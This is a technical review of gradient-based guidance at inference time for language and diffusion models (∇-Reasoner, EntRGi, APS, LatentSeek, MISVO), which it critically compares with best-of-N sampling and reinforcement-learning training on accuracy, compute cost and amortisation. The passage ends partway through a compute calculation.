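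Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem in which Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and increases its value by 150 percent. The model's first answer multiplied 80,000 by 1.5, treated the result as the new value, and concluded that Josh lost $10,000. ∇-Reasoner changed the multiplication sign to a plus sign, so the model began adding the increase to the original price. It later corrected the new value from $120,000 to $200,000, which gives the right profit of $70,000.

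Suppose the language model gave the multiplication sign a probability of 0.6 and the plus sign 0.3. The first term would favour multiplication by log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69. The rest of the draft assumes multiplication, so the second term might favour it by another 0.5. If the reward term favours the plus sign by 2, the three terms together favour the plus sign by 0.81.

The loop can move the logits only slightly in response to this push. Wang and colleagues use the AdamW optimiser, whose steps are usually about as large as the learning rate, and they lower the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 over the 20 steps. Each logit can therefore move by about 0.11 in total, and the gap between two logits can change by about 0.23. At their sampling temperature of 0.5, that change would raise the chance of drawing the plus sign instead of the multiplication sign from 20 to 28 percent. The gradient only shifts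 probability between tokens that are already fairly likely, and the method relies on sampling and selection for any further improvement.

Even so, the basic algorithm is far too slow to use, because each token requires 20 passes forwards and backwards through two large networks and possibly a new continuation. Three shortcuts reduce this cost:

- Gradient caching reuses the derivatives with respect to the tokens until the highest-scoring token changes at some position. Such changes are rare, so caching avoids 63.8 percent of the passes that compute gradients.
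- Trajectory reuse takes the rest of the current response as the draft for the next position. This avoids 74.1 percent of the token-by-token generation. The algorithm also stops revising after eight rollouts.
- Token selection skips positions where the model is confident or the gradient is small, which rules out 89.2 percent of the optimisation steps. The entropy threshold is 0.25. For a choice between two tokens, this corresponds to probabilities of about 93 and 7 percent if the entropy uses natural logarithms.

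Wang and colleagues report that without any one of these shortcuts, a single problem often took several hours.

### Does ∇-Reasoner beat sampling?

A reward model can also improve responses without a gradient. Best-of-8 generates eight responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Self-consistency generates several responses and returns the most common final answer, so it doesn't need a reward model. Wang and colleagues compared ∇-Reasoner with these two methods and with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. All the sampling methods could use up to eight rollouts. The table gives the percentage of maths problems that two 7-billion-parameter models solved.

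| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Greedy decoding | 43.8 | 33.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| | Self-consistency | 69.8 | 49.4 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| | Best-of-8 | 70.2 | 50.1 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| | ∇-Reasoner | 71.0 | 51.5 | 23.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Greedy decoding | 71.2 | 43.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| | Self-consistency | 76.6 | 55.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
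| | Best-of-8 | 77.8 | 55.9 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
| | ∇-Reasoner | 80.4 | 56.8 | 26.6 | 20.0 |

According to its abstract, ∇-Reasoner achieves an improvement of more than 20 percent on a challenging benchmark. In the paper's table, only greedy decoding trails it by that much. On MATH-500, ∇-Reasoner scores 27.2 percentage points higher than greedy decoding with the base model, but best-of-8 achieves 26.4 of those points without using a gradient. The remaining 0.8 points correspond to four problems out of 500 in a single run, and the standard error of a score near 70 percent on that many problems is about 2 points.

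∇-Reasoner beat best-of-8 in all eight comparisons in the table and in two more with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by about 2 points on average. The largest gap was 4.1 points, on AIME 2024, where the scores are averages over four runs.

Self-consistency scored highest on AIME 2025 with both models, although Wang and colleagues write that their method leads on every benchmark for the instruct model. Best-of-8 also scored below self-consistency there, so the reward model probably gave higher scores to wrong solutions on these problems. ∇-Reasoner uses the same reward model to compute its gradient and to choose between responses. Replacing that reward model with one twice the size raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 0.3 on AMC.

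The share of new candidates that fail to improve the reward is more direct evidence about the gradient. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this rejection rate was 32.8 percent with ∇-Reasoner and 65.9 percent with best-of-8. The best-of-8 rate is what we would expect by chance. The first of eight independent responses is always the best so far, the second is the best so far with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. These probabilities add up to 2.72, so on average 5.28 of the eight responses, or 66 percent, don't beat the best earlier one.

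However, this comparison exaggerates the effect of the gradient. A late response in best-of-8 has to outscore up to seven others, each written from scratch. A candidate in ∇-Reasoner shares its opening with the current response and competes only on what follows, which is easier. A fair control would redraw the same tokens from the original logits, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. That control should reject at least half of its candidates, because two random continuations of the same opening are equally likely to win, and a current response that has already won a comparison is harder to beat. ∇-Reasoner rejected between 29 and 40 percent across three models, so the gradient does seem to lead to tokens that the reward model scores higher. The rejection rate doesn't measure whether the resulting answers are correct.

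### What does ∇-Reasoner cost?

Wang and colleagues report that ∇-Reasoner needs up to 40.2 percent fewer model calls than sampling. They count a pass over a whole sequence, even one of 1,000 tokens, as one call, the same as decoding a single token. They justify this by noting that a processor can handle all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, so with ideal hardware the pass could take about as long as decoding one token.

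The appendix gives two more familiar measures, running time and arithmetic operations, for 83 AMC problems on eight GPUs. Each method's steps were recorded and then replayed in large batches. ∇-Reasoner took 152.1 seconds and best-of-8 took 136.1. Generation was faster with ∇-Reasoner, at 106.2 seconds, but the optimisation added 45.9. ∇-Reasoner also performed about 26 times as many arithmetic operations as best-of-8.

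At roughly equal accuracy, ∇-Reasoner was 12 percent slower than best-of-N with eight responses and used far more computation. With the same amount of arithmetic, best-of-N could generate about 200 responses, although this would take longer than running ∇-Reasoner because decoding one token at a time uses a processor less efficiently. The extra responses would probably improve best-of-N somewhat, but Wang and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal arithmetic.

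### Guidance in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models predict every position at each step, so a reward model can score a rough version of the whole response before generation finishes.

*TESS 2* (Tae, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) is a diffusion language model that keeps text in a continuous form during generation. It represents each token as a list of numbers, one per vocabulary item, with 5 for the token itself and −5 for all the others. The model starts from random numbers and refines them, typically over 100 steps. At each step, it converts its current prediction into soft tokens, passes them to the reward model, and adds a multiple of the reward's gradient to the predicted logits.

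With a multiplier of 0.25, this guidance raised the model's score by 3 points on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges responses to general instructions. Much larger multipliers produced text that was mostly dashes but still had a high reward. Tae and colleagues compared the guided model with the unguided one, so their result doesn't show whether choosing the best of several unguided responses would have worked as well.

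Masked diffusion models, which fill in real tokens step by step, need a way to connect those tokens to the gradient. *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (Rout, Lugmayr et al., 2025) introduces Anchored Posterior Sampling (APS) for this purpose. APS is mainly for image restoration, where the model must produce a sharp image that matches a blurred or low-resolution input. The model represents an image as a grid of tokens, and the reward measures how closely the generated image would match the input after the same blurring or downscaling.

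APS optimises a separate table of logits at each step, so it never differentiates through the large diffusion network. The objective favours a good match but also keeps the table close to the network's predictions. APS computes the average embedding at each position and rounds it to the embedding of a real token. In this image model, every embedding entry is 1 or −1, so an average of (0.3, −0.2, 0.8) rounds to (1, −1, 1). The straight-through estimator then carries the gradient back through the rounding. A single backward pass gives a derivative for every vocabulary entry at every position. APS also uses the optimised table to fill in first the positions where the rounded token has a high probability.

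In one image test, Rout and colleagues compared APS, which uses the reward's gradient, with SVDD-PM, a guidance method that uses only the reward's value. The task was to enlarge low-resolution photographs of faces. The signal-to-noise ratio was 27.50 decibels for APS and 12.08 for SVDD-PM, so the squared error was about 35 times smaller with APS. Another gradient method, which scores soft tokens instead of rounded ones, reached 26.93 decibels, so nearly all of APS's advantage came from using a gradient rather than from rounding. But image restoration suits gradients unusually well, because each token affects one part of the picture and the error changes smoothly as that part improves. The score of a written answer, by contrast, often depends on combinations of words.

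There is much less evidence for APS on text. Rout and colleagues guided the diffusion language model Dream-7B with a small reward model on 20 questions. The average score from a separate, larger judge rose from 3.75 to 4.58. Twenty questions are too few for a precise estimate, and the comparison doesn't include best-of-N.

### How EntRGi mixes soft and real tokens

Tejaswi and colleagues' method, EntRGi, builds on APS. It tries to balance the two errors introduced earlier: the soft token's distance from the nearest real token, and its distance from the sampled token. Let q be the predicted distribution over the K vocabulary entries at one position, and let E_k be the reward model's embedding of entry k. The soft token e_soft is the average of these embeddings, weighted by q, and e_hard is the embedding of a token sampled from q. The two errors are

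vocabulary error = min_k ‖e_soft − E_k‖

approximation error = ‖e_hard − e_soft‖

Scoring soft tokens avoids the approximation error, and scoring real tokens, as APS does, avoids the vocabulary error.

EntRGi gives the reward model a mixture of the two:

e = (1 − w) e_soft + w e_hard, with w = H(q) / log K

H(q) is the entropy of the distribution and log K is its maximum, so w lies between 0 and 1. When the prediction is confident, w is near 0 and the reward model receives an almost pure soft token, which does little harm because the soft token is then close to a real one. When the distribution is flat, w is near 1 and the reward model receives an almost real token. The gradient always flows through the soft part.

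Tejaswi and colleagues argue that EntRGi improves on APS at every level of entropy because it multiplies the approximation error by w. But EntRGi brings back a vocabulary error, which APS doesn't have. They show that this error is at most (1 − w) times the distance between the soft token and the real token, and assume that the reward model stays accurate when the error is small.

The error isn't always small. In the paper's experiments, log K is about 11. An even choice between two words has an entropy of only 0.69, so w is about 0.06. If the two words have embeddings 0 and 1, the soft token is 0.5. When the model samples the second word, the reward model receives 0.53, which is nearly halfway between the two words. Even with an equal choice among 100 words, w is only 0.42. EntRGi therefore behaves much like a method that uses only soft tokens, except at positions where the model is very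 uncertain. Such positions are common early in generation, when most of the text is still masked.

At each denoising step, EntRGi updates the logits of all masked positions a few times, sampling new real tokens each time. Then the sampler fills in one position, and the network makes new predictions for the others. As in ∇-Reasoner, the algorithm uses most of the adjusted logits only to decide one token, then discards them. The sampler usually fills in the position where the model is most confident. The gradient has the least influence there, because small changes in the logits barely affect the softmax output when one token has nearly all the probability.

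### Results on Dream-7B

Tejaswi and colleagues tested EntRGi on Dream-7B with prompts from three benchmarks, using a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters. They generated four responses of 128 tokens to each prompt at a sampling temperature of 0.7. They made three gradient updates per denoising step, because text quality fell with more than about four. The table gives the reward of the best of the four responses and an average score from 1 to 5 from a separate judge model with 72 billion parameters.

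| Method | RewardBench-2: reward | Judge | JudgeBench: reward | Judge | RM-Bench: reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four, no guidance | 2.99 | 4.15 | 1.65 | 3.91 | 5.11 | 4.02 |
| Soft tokens only | 3.95 | 4.22 | 2.30 | 3.97 | 5.45 | 4.02 |
| APS | 3.62 | 4.22 | 1.87 | 3.93 | 5.11 | 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 | 4.25 | 2.44 | 3.98 | 5.70 | 4.04 |

EntRGi raised the reward on all three benchmarks. The judge's scores also rose, but by much less: 0.10 on RewardBench-2, 0.07 on JudgeBench and 0.02 on RM-Bench. The RM-Bench gain is about as large as the standard errors. APS didn't beat unguided best-of-four on RM-Bench. The best rewards were equal, and the average APS response scored 2.66, compared with 2.98 without guidance.

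EntRGi's advantage over plain soft tokens is also small. On RewardBench-2, soft tokens alone had a slightly higher average reward (2.23 versus 2.20), which is unsurprising given how small w usually is. Tejaswi and colleagues also tested the reverse of EntRGi's rule, giving real tokens to confident positions and soft tokens to uncertain ones, and the average reward fell to 1.79. This shows that using real tokens at confident positions lowers the reward, but not that using them at uncertain positions helps on this benchmark.

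They also report a relative improvement in reward of about 33 percent over APS. This percentage means little, because a reward model learns only from differences between responses, so its scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the rankings unchanged but make the percentage much smaller.

The gains look larger at a temperature of 0.1, where the best reward on RewardBench-2 was 3.07 with EntRGi and 0.18 without guidance. But the four unguided responses are nearly identical at that temperature, so picking the best of them helps little. Best-of-four at a temperature of 0.7 is a fairer comparison. It scored 2.99 on RewardBench-2 and 5.11 on RM-Bench, compared with 4.90 on RM-Bench for EntRGi at the low temperature.

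A larger reward model helped every method. Increasing the reward model's size from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters raised EntRGi's average judge score across the benchmarks from 4.04 to 4.12. With the smallest reward model, unguided best-of-four had the highest judge score on RM-Bench, 4.01 compared with EntRGi's 3.98. A weak reward model may still be good enough to choose between finished responses even when its gradient doesn't guide generation well.

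### Does guidance still win at equal cost?

The main comparison gives each method four responses, but guided responses take more compute. In an appendix, Tejaswi and colleagues measure speed on 32 prompts from RewardBench-2, with reward models of two sizes. The next table gives throughput in samples per second, along with the best and average rewards.

| Method | Throughput | Best reward (0.6B) | Average reward (0.6B) | Best reward (1.7B) | Average reward (1.7B) |
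|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four, no guidance | 0.31 | 1.89 | 0.69 | 2.49 | 1.09 |
| EntRGi, one update per step | 0.29 to 0.31 | 1.77 | 1.04 | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| EntRGi, three updates per step | 0.14 to 0.16 | 2.16 | 1.39 | 2.80 | 1.83 |

The main EntRGi results use three updates, which in this test ran at about half the speed of best-of-four. The two methods' budgets match only when EntRGi uses one update. With one update, EntRGi's best reward was higher than best-of-four's under one reward model and lower under the other, but 32 prompts are too few to separate such close results. Its average response was clearly better under both reward models.

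The real difference in time may be larger. Tejaswi and colleagues don't state how many guided responses per prompt these timings cover, but they fit two better than four. With the smaller reward model, two unguided responses took 1.7 seconds. The time rose to 3.2 seconds with one gradient update per step and 6.3 seconds with three, so each update added about 1.5 seconds. If the guided timings do cover two responses, four guided responses with three updates, as in the main experiments, would take about four times as long as four unguided ones.

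The better average from guidance matters to a developer who generates only one response per prompt. But the developer could instead use the reward model to rank several finished responses, and guidance showed no clear advantage over ranking in the equal-compute test.

Computation can also be used to run more denoising steps in the diffusion model. In a test by Tejaswi and colleagues, guidance didn't make up for running fewer. When they halved the number of steps from 128 to 64, EntRGi's best reward on RewardBench-2 fell to 2.34, below the 2.99 that best-of-four reached with 128 steps and no guidance.

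### What does guidance require?

The reward must be differentiable, which excludes unit tests and answer checkers. ∇-Reasoner therefore uses a learned reward model even for maths, where a program could check the final answer if the solution were known. Best-of-N works with both differentiable and non-differentiable rewards.

Like GRADE, ∇-Reasoner and TESS 2 require the reward model to use the same vocabulary as the language model. Tae and colleagues built TESS 2 from Mistral-7B and trained their own reward model from it as well. Dream-7B can use reward models from the Qwen3 family because it was built from a Qwen model.

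Tejaswi and colleagues tried to relax this requirement with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with its own tokenizer. The Qwen3 reward model's vocabulary contains only 45 percent of LLaDA's tokens, and a Llama reward model's contains 55 percent. They replaced the embedding of every missing token with zeros. If a missing token has a probability of 0.6, it contributes nothing to the soft token, and the reward model receives only the other 40 percent of the mixture.

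EntRGi still raised the best reward on RewardBench-2, from 1.77 to 2.80 with the Qwen3 model and from 5.34 to 6.40 with the Llama model. These scores come from the finished text, tokenized with the reward model's own tokenizer, so the distorted inputs don't affect the measurement. However, the results for LLaDA include no scores from the separate judge, so it isn't clear whether the responses improved by any standard other than the reward model's. Best-of-N avoids the mismatch because it scores only finished text.

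Finally, the system has to run backward passes while serving users. In the main EntRGi experiments, a 128-token response takes 128 denoising steps with three updates each, or 384 forward and backward passes through the reward model. ∇-Reasoner needs fewer optimisation rounds because of its shortcuts, but it differentiates through the language model as well as the reward model. Software for serving language models is designed only for forward passes, and Wang and colleagues note that adding gradient steps to it would require careful redesign.

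## What is gained and lost by storing the improvement in the weights?

Guidance repeats its gradient steps for every response. Training takes its gradient steps once and stores the improvement in the weights, so all later responses benefit without further steps. This is called amortisation. The drawback is that the same weights have to work for every prompt.

### The distribution that both approaches aim for

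Training and guidance can pursue the same objective. For one prompt, let π_ref be the original model's distribution over responses and q a new distribution. A common objective favours a high average reward and penalises drift from the original model:

λ E_q[r(y)] − KL(q ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ π_ref) is the average of log q(y) − log π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from q. It is zero when q and π_ref are identical and positive otherwise. The number λ sets the weight of the reward.

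The best q has a simple formula. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives λ r(y) = log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel:

λ E_q[r(y)] − KL(q ‖ π_ref) = log Z − KL(q ‖ π*)

Since log Z doesn't depend on q, the objective is highest when q equals π*.

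In the earlier example, the model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second earns a reward of 1. With λ = 2, the second answer's weight becomes 0.3 × e² = 2.22, and the others stay at 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing by the sum, 2.92, gives (0.17, 0.76, 0.07). The objective is then log 2.92 = 1.07, compared with 0.6 for the original model. A model that always gives the correct answer scores 0.80 because it moves too far from the original.

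With a pass-or-fail reward, the target multiplies the odds of passing by e^λ. At λ = 2, a 30 percent success rate rises to 76 percent, but a 1 percent rate rises only to 7 percent, so even a perfect optimiser of this objective would leave most of the hardest problems unsolved.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, derive the same target for models that generate images or biological sequences. They treat classifier guidance and PPO as two ways to approach it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights until the model's own samples follow π* as closely as possible, whereas ideal guidance draws samples from π* directly without changing the weights.

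Sampling from π* doesn't require a gradient. In the three-answer example, we could draw answers from the original model, always accept the correct one, and accept a wrong one with probability e⁻² = 0.135. The accepted answers follow π* exactly, and each takes about 2.5 draws. When λ is large and good responses are rare, this method takes far too many draws, so practical methods approximate π* instead.

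Many current training recipes don't aim for π*. Mellum2 and Aryabhata 2, for example, were trained without the penalty for drift, so nothing in their objective stops the model from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. How far such a model drifts depends on how long training runs.

### Is guidance "deamortized" PPO?

Wang and colleagues call gradient descent on a single response "deamortized" PPO, where "PPO" refers to the objective with the KL penalty, not to PPO's clipping or critic. Their Theorem 4.1 states that moving individual samples in the right way produces the same distribution as optimising the whole model.

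The theorem represents a response as a continuous vector x. It starts from a sample of the original model and moves it according to

dx/dt = −∇L(x) + √2 ε(t), with L(x) = −λ r(x) − log π_ref(x)

where ε(t) is random noise. These are the Langevin dynamics that COLD uses, applied to ∇-Reasoner's loss. In the long run, the density of the samples is proportional to exp(−L(x)), which equals π_ref(x) exp(λ r(x)), so the samples follow π*.

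The theorem also describes the path to π*. At each moment, the distribution of the samples changes in the direction that improves the KL-regularised objective fastest, with distance measured by how far probability has to move. Wang and colleagues conclude that training and guidance are both forms of statistical inference. Training fits shared parameters, while guidance treats each sample as a particle that needs its own computation.

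A small example shows how much the conclusion depends on the noise and on running to convergence. Suppose the model outputs one number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the reward is that number, and λ = 2. Then π* is a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation.

| Procedure | Mean of the samples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 1 |
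| Noisy dynamics, run to convergence | 2 | 1 |
| Noiseless dynamics, run to convergence | 2 | 0 |
| 20 noiseless steps of size 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Without noise, every sample ends at the same point. Samples stay close to where they started if only a few steps are taken. ∇-Reasoner takes 20 noiseless steps, so its inner loop resembles the last row, although its AdamW optimiser sizes the steps differently. Real reward functions also have many separate peaks, and noisy dynamics can take an extremely long time to move between them.

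∇-Reasoner also departs from the theorem by following a biased gradient, using the result to choose only one token at a time, and keeping whichever complete response has the higher reward, even if the other is more probable under the language model. The theorem shows that training and an idealised form of guidance have the same target, but it doesn't imply that ∇-Reasoner's responses follow π* or match a trained model's.

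### ∇-Reasoner compared with GRPO

Wang and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO on 35,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection and tested it against the untrained model under ∇-Reasoner. They ran MATH-500 once and the smaller benchmarks four times. The last column gives the difference in scores as a number of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Attempts | GRPO | ∇-Reasoner | Difference in correct answers |
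|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 70.8% | 71.0% | 1 more with ∇-Reasoner |
| AMC | 332 | 52.8% | 51.5% | about 4 more with GRPO |
| AIME 2024 | 120 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 3 more with ∇-Reasoner |
| AIME 2025 | 120 | 16.7% | 15.0% | 2 more with GRPO |

Across 1,072 attempts, the two methods' totals differ by about two correct answers. This rules out a large advantage for either method on MATH-500, but the samples are too small to show that the methods are equally good.

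The trained model reaches this accuracy without search at test time. ∇-Reasoner avoids the training run, but it relies on a 4-billion-parameter reward model that other developers trained, and the comparison leaves out that training.

Wang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by applying ∇-Reasoner to models already trained with reinforcement learning, but leave this for future work. If the gains were additive, guidance would be producing improvements that training had missed; if not, both methods would probably be using the same abilities of the base model.

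The training method also affects how much the model improves. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model to imitate 10,000 worked solutions, it scored 65.8 percent on MATH-500 and 36.4 percent on AMC, well below GRPO.

### Transfer and interference

Training on one set of prompts can improve the responses to others. With greedy decoding, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 43.8 percent of MATH-500 before GRPO training on the NuminaMath problems and 70.8 percent after. Part of this gain may come from presenting answers in the expected format, but that also transfers to new prompts.

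A trained model also needs no reward when it answers. Developers can therefore train it with an answer checker on problems with known solutions, even though no checker is available for a user's new question. Code is a partial exception, because a user can supply unit tests with the request.

Updating shared weights can also cause damage. Li and colleagues, who developed LatentSeek, fine-tuned five models on 25,000 examples from Magpie, a collection of instructions with model-written answers. All five models scored lower on MATH-500 afterward, and their average fell from 60.8 to 49.1 percent. This was imitation training, so it doesn't show how much interference reinforcement learning causes. But any update to shared weights carries the same risk, including one that stores a way of exploiting a faulty reward. Guidance avoids lasting damage because it discards its changes after each response.

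Interference can arise even when every prompt belongs to the same task. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which the original model gives with equal probability. A is correct for three quarters of the prompts and B for the rest. The trainer can adjust only one number, and increasing it raises the probability of A equally for every prompt.

With λ = 2, using the best distribution for each prompt separately gives the correct answer 88 percent of the time. The best shared setting gives A 73 percent of the time, which raises accuracy from 50 to 73 percent on prompts where A is correct but lowers it to 27 percent on the others. Average accuracy across all prompts is 62 percent.

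Real networks can distinguish between prompts and respond differently to them, so the compromise is less stark. But when two prompts have similar internal representations and need opposite changes, an update for one can still worsen the response to the other.

### The amortisation gap

Variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions, has a measure of how much is lost through this compromise. These methods often need a separate approximate distribution for every data point. They can optimise each distribution individually or train one network to output one for any data point. The amortisation gap is the difference, for a given data point, between the objective's best value within the same family of distributions and its value for the network's output.

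For a language model, the equivalent is the gap between the best value of the KL-regularised objective for one prompt and the value the trained model achieves. If optimising for that prompt alone can reach π*, then by the identity derived earlier this gap equals KL(π_θ ‖ π*), where π_θ is the trained model's distribution.

In the example with A and B, the gap is 0.08 for a prompt where A is correct and 1.01 for a prompt where B is correct, and the average is 0.31. The loss on a minority of prompts can therefore be much larger than the average.

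Wang and colleagues describe training as amortising the optimisation of individual samples, but they don't measure how far a trained model falls short of optimising each sample separately. Their comparison with GRPO can't show this gap, because it measures accuracy instead of the shared objective, and ∇-Reasoner doesn't reach the optimum for each sample. One could measure the gap by starting from a trained model, optimising the same objective further for each test prompt separately, and recording the improvement after checking that the optimisation had converged.

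Li and colleagues found that LatentSeek raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which had already gone through post-training, from 63.3 to 73.3 percent, while choosing the best of several responses gave no improvement. So changing individual responses can still help after training. But the gain is three problems out of 30, and LatentSeek used a different reward from the one used in post-training, so it doesn't measure an amortisation gap.

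### Optimising a response without a reward gradient

Optimising each response separately doesn't require a differentiable reward. LatentSeek, introduced earlier, adjusts the hidden states behind the opening of an answer, usually the first 5 to 20 percent. Its score-function estimate for each hidden state z_t is

r(x, y) ∇ log π(y_t | z_t)

LatentSeek's reward lies between −1 and 0 and comes from the model checking its own final result, its reading of the problem, its calculations and whether its answer is complete. The method stops when the reward passes a threshold or after ten updates.

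Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.2 percentage points over best-of-N on GSM8K across five models. That figure applies to only one of their two prompts.

| Output format requested | Single answer | Best of 3 | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a box | 73.4% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| Answer in JSON, a structured data format | 61.6% | 62.0% | 77.2% |

The gain over best-of-3 is 2.8 points when the prompt asks for a boxed answer. The larger gain with JSON comes partly from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its score for a single answer fell from 68 percent with the boxed format to 15 percent with JSON, so it probably had more trouble with the format than with the mathematics. LatentSeek raised the JSON score to 44 percent, using a learning rate of 10 instead of the 0.03 or 0.05 used in all other cases.

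Li and colleagues also compared LatentSeek with best-of-10 on the JSON prompt. The average gain fell to 10.5 points, or 3.9 points without the smallest model. Best-of-10 needed at least five times as much generation, so LatentSeek still used less computation.

LatentSeek's gain doesn't necessarily come from a useful gradient direction. The method decodes greedily, has no baseline and never gives a positive reward, so each update makes the current tokens less likely, and the reward affects only the size of the gradient. Adam then rescales the gradient, which removes much of this difference in size. The reward probably matters more as a signal for when to stop.

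The average number of updates fits this explanation, at 0.6 per problem with the boxed format and 1.3 with JSON, so the model often accepted its first answer. In another test, the reward was 0 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. Li and colleagues describe this search as close to blind exploration, yet it raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 80.2 to 90.2 percent. The test used the known answers to decide when to stop, so it wouldn't work on questions whose answers are unknown.

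Li and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the reward's guidance matters. Adding random noise to the hidden states once gave 72 percent with the boxed format and 61 percent with JSON, about the same as a single answer. Replacing the reward with a constant −1 gave 63 percent with JSON. But neither control lets the model stop when it judges an answer correct, so the controls don't separate the effect of the gradient from that of stopping at the right time.

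LatentSeek has no penalty for unlikely text, and its output can become garbled. One solution opens with "Let find this, let'll more understand it" but still reaches the correct answer. Li and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the best reasoning for a model can differ from human reasoning. The same cases could equally show that the model finds the right answer despite the garbled text.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a penalty. Its method, MISVO, adds an adjustable vector to the final hidden state at each position. It repeatedly samples a group of responses, scores them, and updates the vectors with a score-function estimate and a leave-one-out baseline, so the reward can be any program or outside service that returns a number. MISVO returns the best response found in any round.

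To limit the drift, MISVO estimates how much each vector changes the token probabilities. The estimate is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities. In the three-answer example, raising the correct answer's logit by 2 produces π* exactly. The estimated penalty is ½ × 2² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, close to the true divergence of 0.45. Raising all three logits by 2 incurs no penalty, because the probabilities stay the same. A penalty on the vector's length would not distinguish changes that alter the probabilities from changes that don't.

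With longer responses, even perfectly optimised vectors usually can't reach π*. The best change at a position depends on the preceding text, but MISVO adds the same vector at that position in every sampled response. Optimising each prompt separately avoids the compromise between prompts but doesn't remove this limitation.

Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with best-of-N using the same number of responses per prompt for each, either 256 or 1,024 depending on the model. The unit-test results are averages over three runs on 120 programming problems from the MBPP+ benchmark.

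| Model | Best-of-N, tests passed | MISVO, tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 70.3% | 73.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 73.9% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The two gains are about as large as the variation between runs, so the evidence for an advantage on code is weak. Both methods also chose their final response using the same tests that produced these scores.

On 500 prompts from a preference dataset, MISVO scored higher than best-of-N with all four models tested, by 0.44 to 1.02 points on the reward model's scale. AISP, an earlier steering method, scored higher than MISVO with Llama-3-8B. Entesari and colleagues report that MISVO had the best average reward in six of seven settings, but it only tied for the best in one of the six, code with Llama-3-8B. On the preference prompts, the reward model that guided the search also scored the final responses, so a higher score doesn't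 establish that people would prefer them.

### Can a constant vector replace the trained weights?

The vectors in MISVO are specific to one prompt. Vectors that stay the same for every prompt act as extra bias terms in the network and store the improvement in the model. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning such fixed vectors can reproduce, though in image and video generators rather than language models.

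Researchers froze each original model and, without using the reward, fitted vectors that made its predictions match those of a version trained with reinforcement learning. The vectors could vary between layers, between stages of generation and between the image and text parts of the network, but not between prompts. For the image model SD3.5-M, the vectors contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the trained LoRA matrices.

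Across six trained image models, the vectors reproduced 90.0 to 96.3 percent of the gain in reward on test prompts. The rewards measured legible text, correct arrangements of objects and human preference. Averaging the changes that training had made to the network's activations recovered only 12 to 79 percent. A constant vector can therefore be sufficient even when averaging the changes is a poor way to find it.

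Meral and colleagues also trained only the vectors with reinforcement learning, starting from zero. On text rendering and preference, the gains were 104.6 and 103.6 percent of those from training the weights. So the vectors can learn from a scalar reward without copying a trained model.

A constant vector can help with different prompts in different ways because the rest of the network still responds to the prompt. When Meral and colleagues blocked the vectors' effect on the information that image tokens take from text tokens, most of the gain disappeared. The vectors seem to make the frozen model use abilities it already had.

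If one constant is enough for most prompts, those prompts don't need strongly conflicting changes, which suggests that sharing an improvement across prompts can sacrifice little performance on these rewards. But this doesn't bound the amortisation gap, because Meral and colleagues compare the vectors with a trained model, not with the best result for each prompt. If training had missed large improvements on individual prompts, the vectors could match the trained model's full gain and still miss those improvements.

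Evidence from language models suggests something similar. Meral and colleagues cite Sinii and colleagues, who found that steering vectors trained on a maths reward matched or nearly matched full reinforcement learning. They also cite Venhoff and colleagues, who closed most of the gap to reasoning models with vectors that a classifier switches on when needed. Because which vectors are applied depends on the text, their result doesn't show that a single constant vector is enough for reasoning.

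### When does training cost less?

A rough calculation shows how many times a developer must use an improvement before training takes less total compute than guidance. The illustrative figures below assume a 7-billion-parameter language model, a 4-billion-parameter reward model, and 500-token responses. Training uses 35,000 prompts with eight rollouts each, and guidance takes 20 gradient steps per response.

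The calculation counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For each parameter and token, it assumes:

- 2 FLOP to generate or score text
- 6 FLOP for a weight update, including the forward pass
- 4 FLOP for a forward pass and a backward pass that computes gradients only for the inputs

It ignores the tokens of the prompt and the extra cost of attention over long texts.

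Training produces 280,000 rollouts, or 140 million tokens. Generating them takes 2.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, scoring them takes 1.1 × 10¹⁸, and updating the weights takes 5.9 × 10¹⁸. The total is about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

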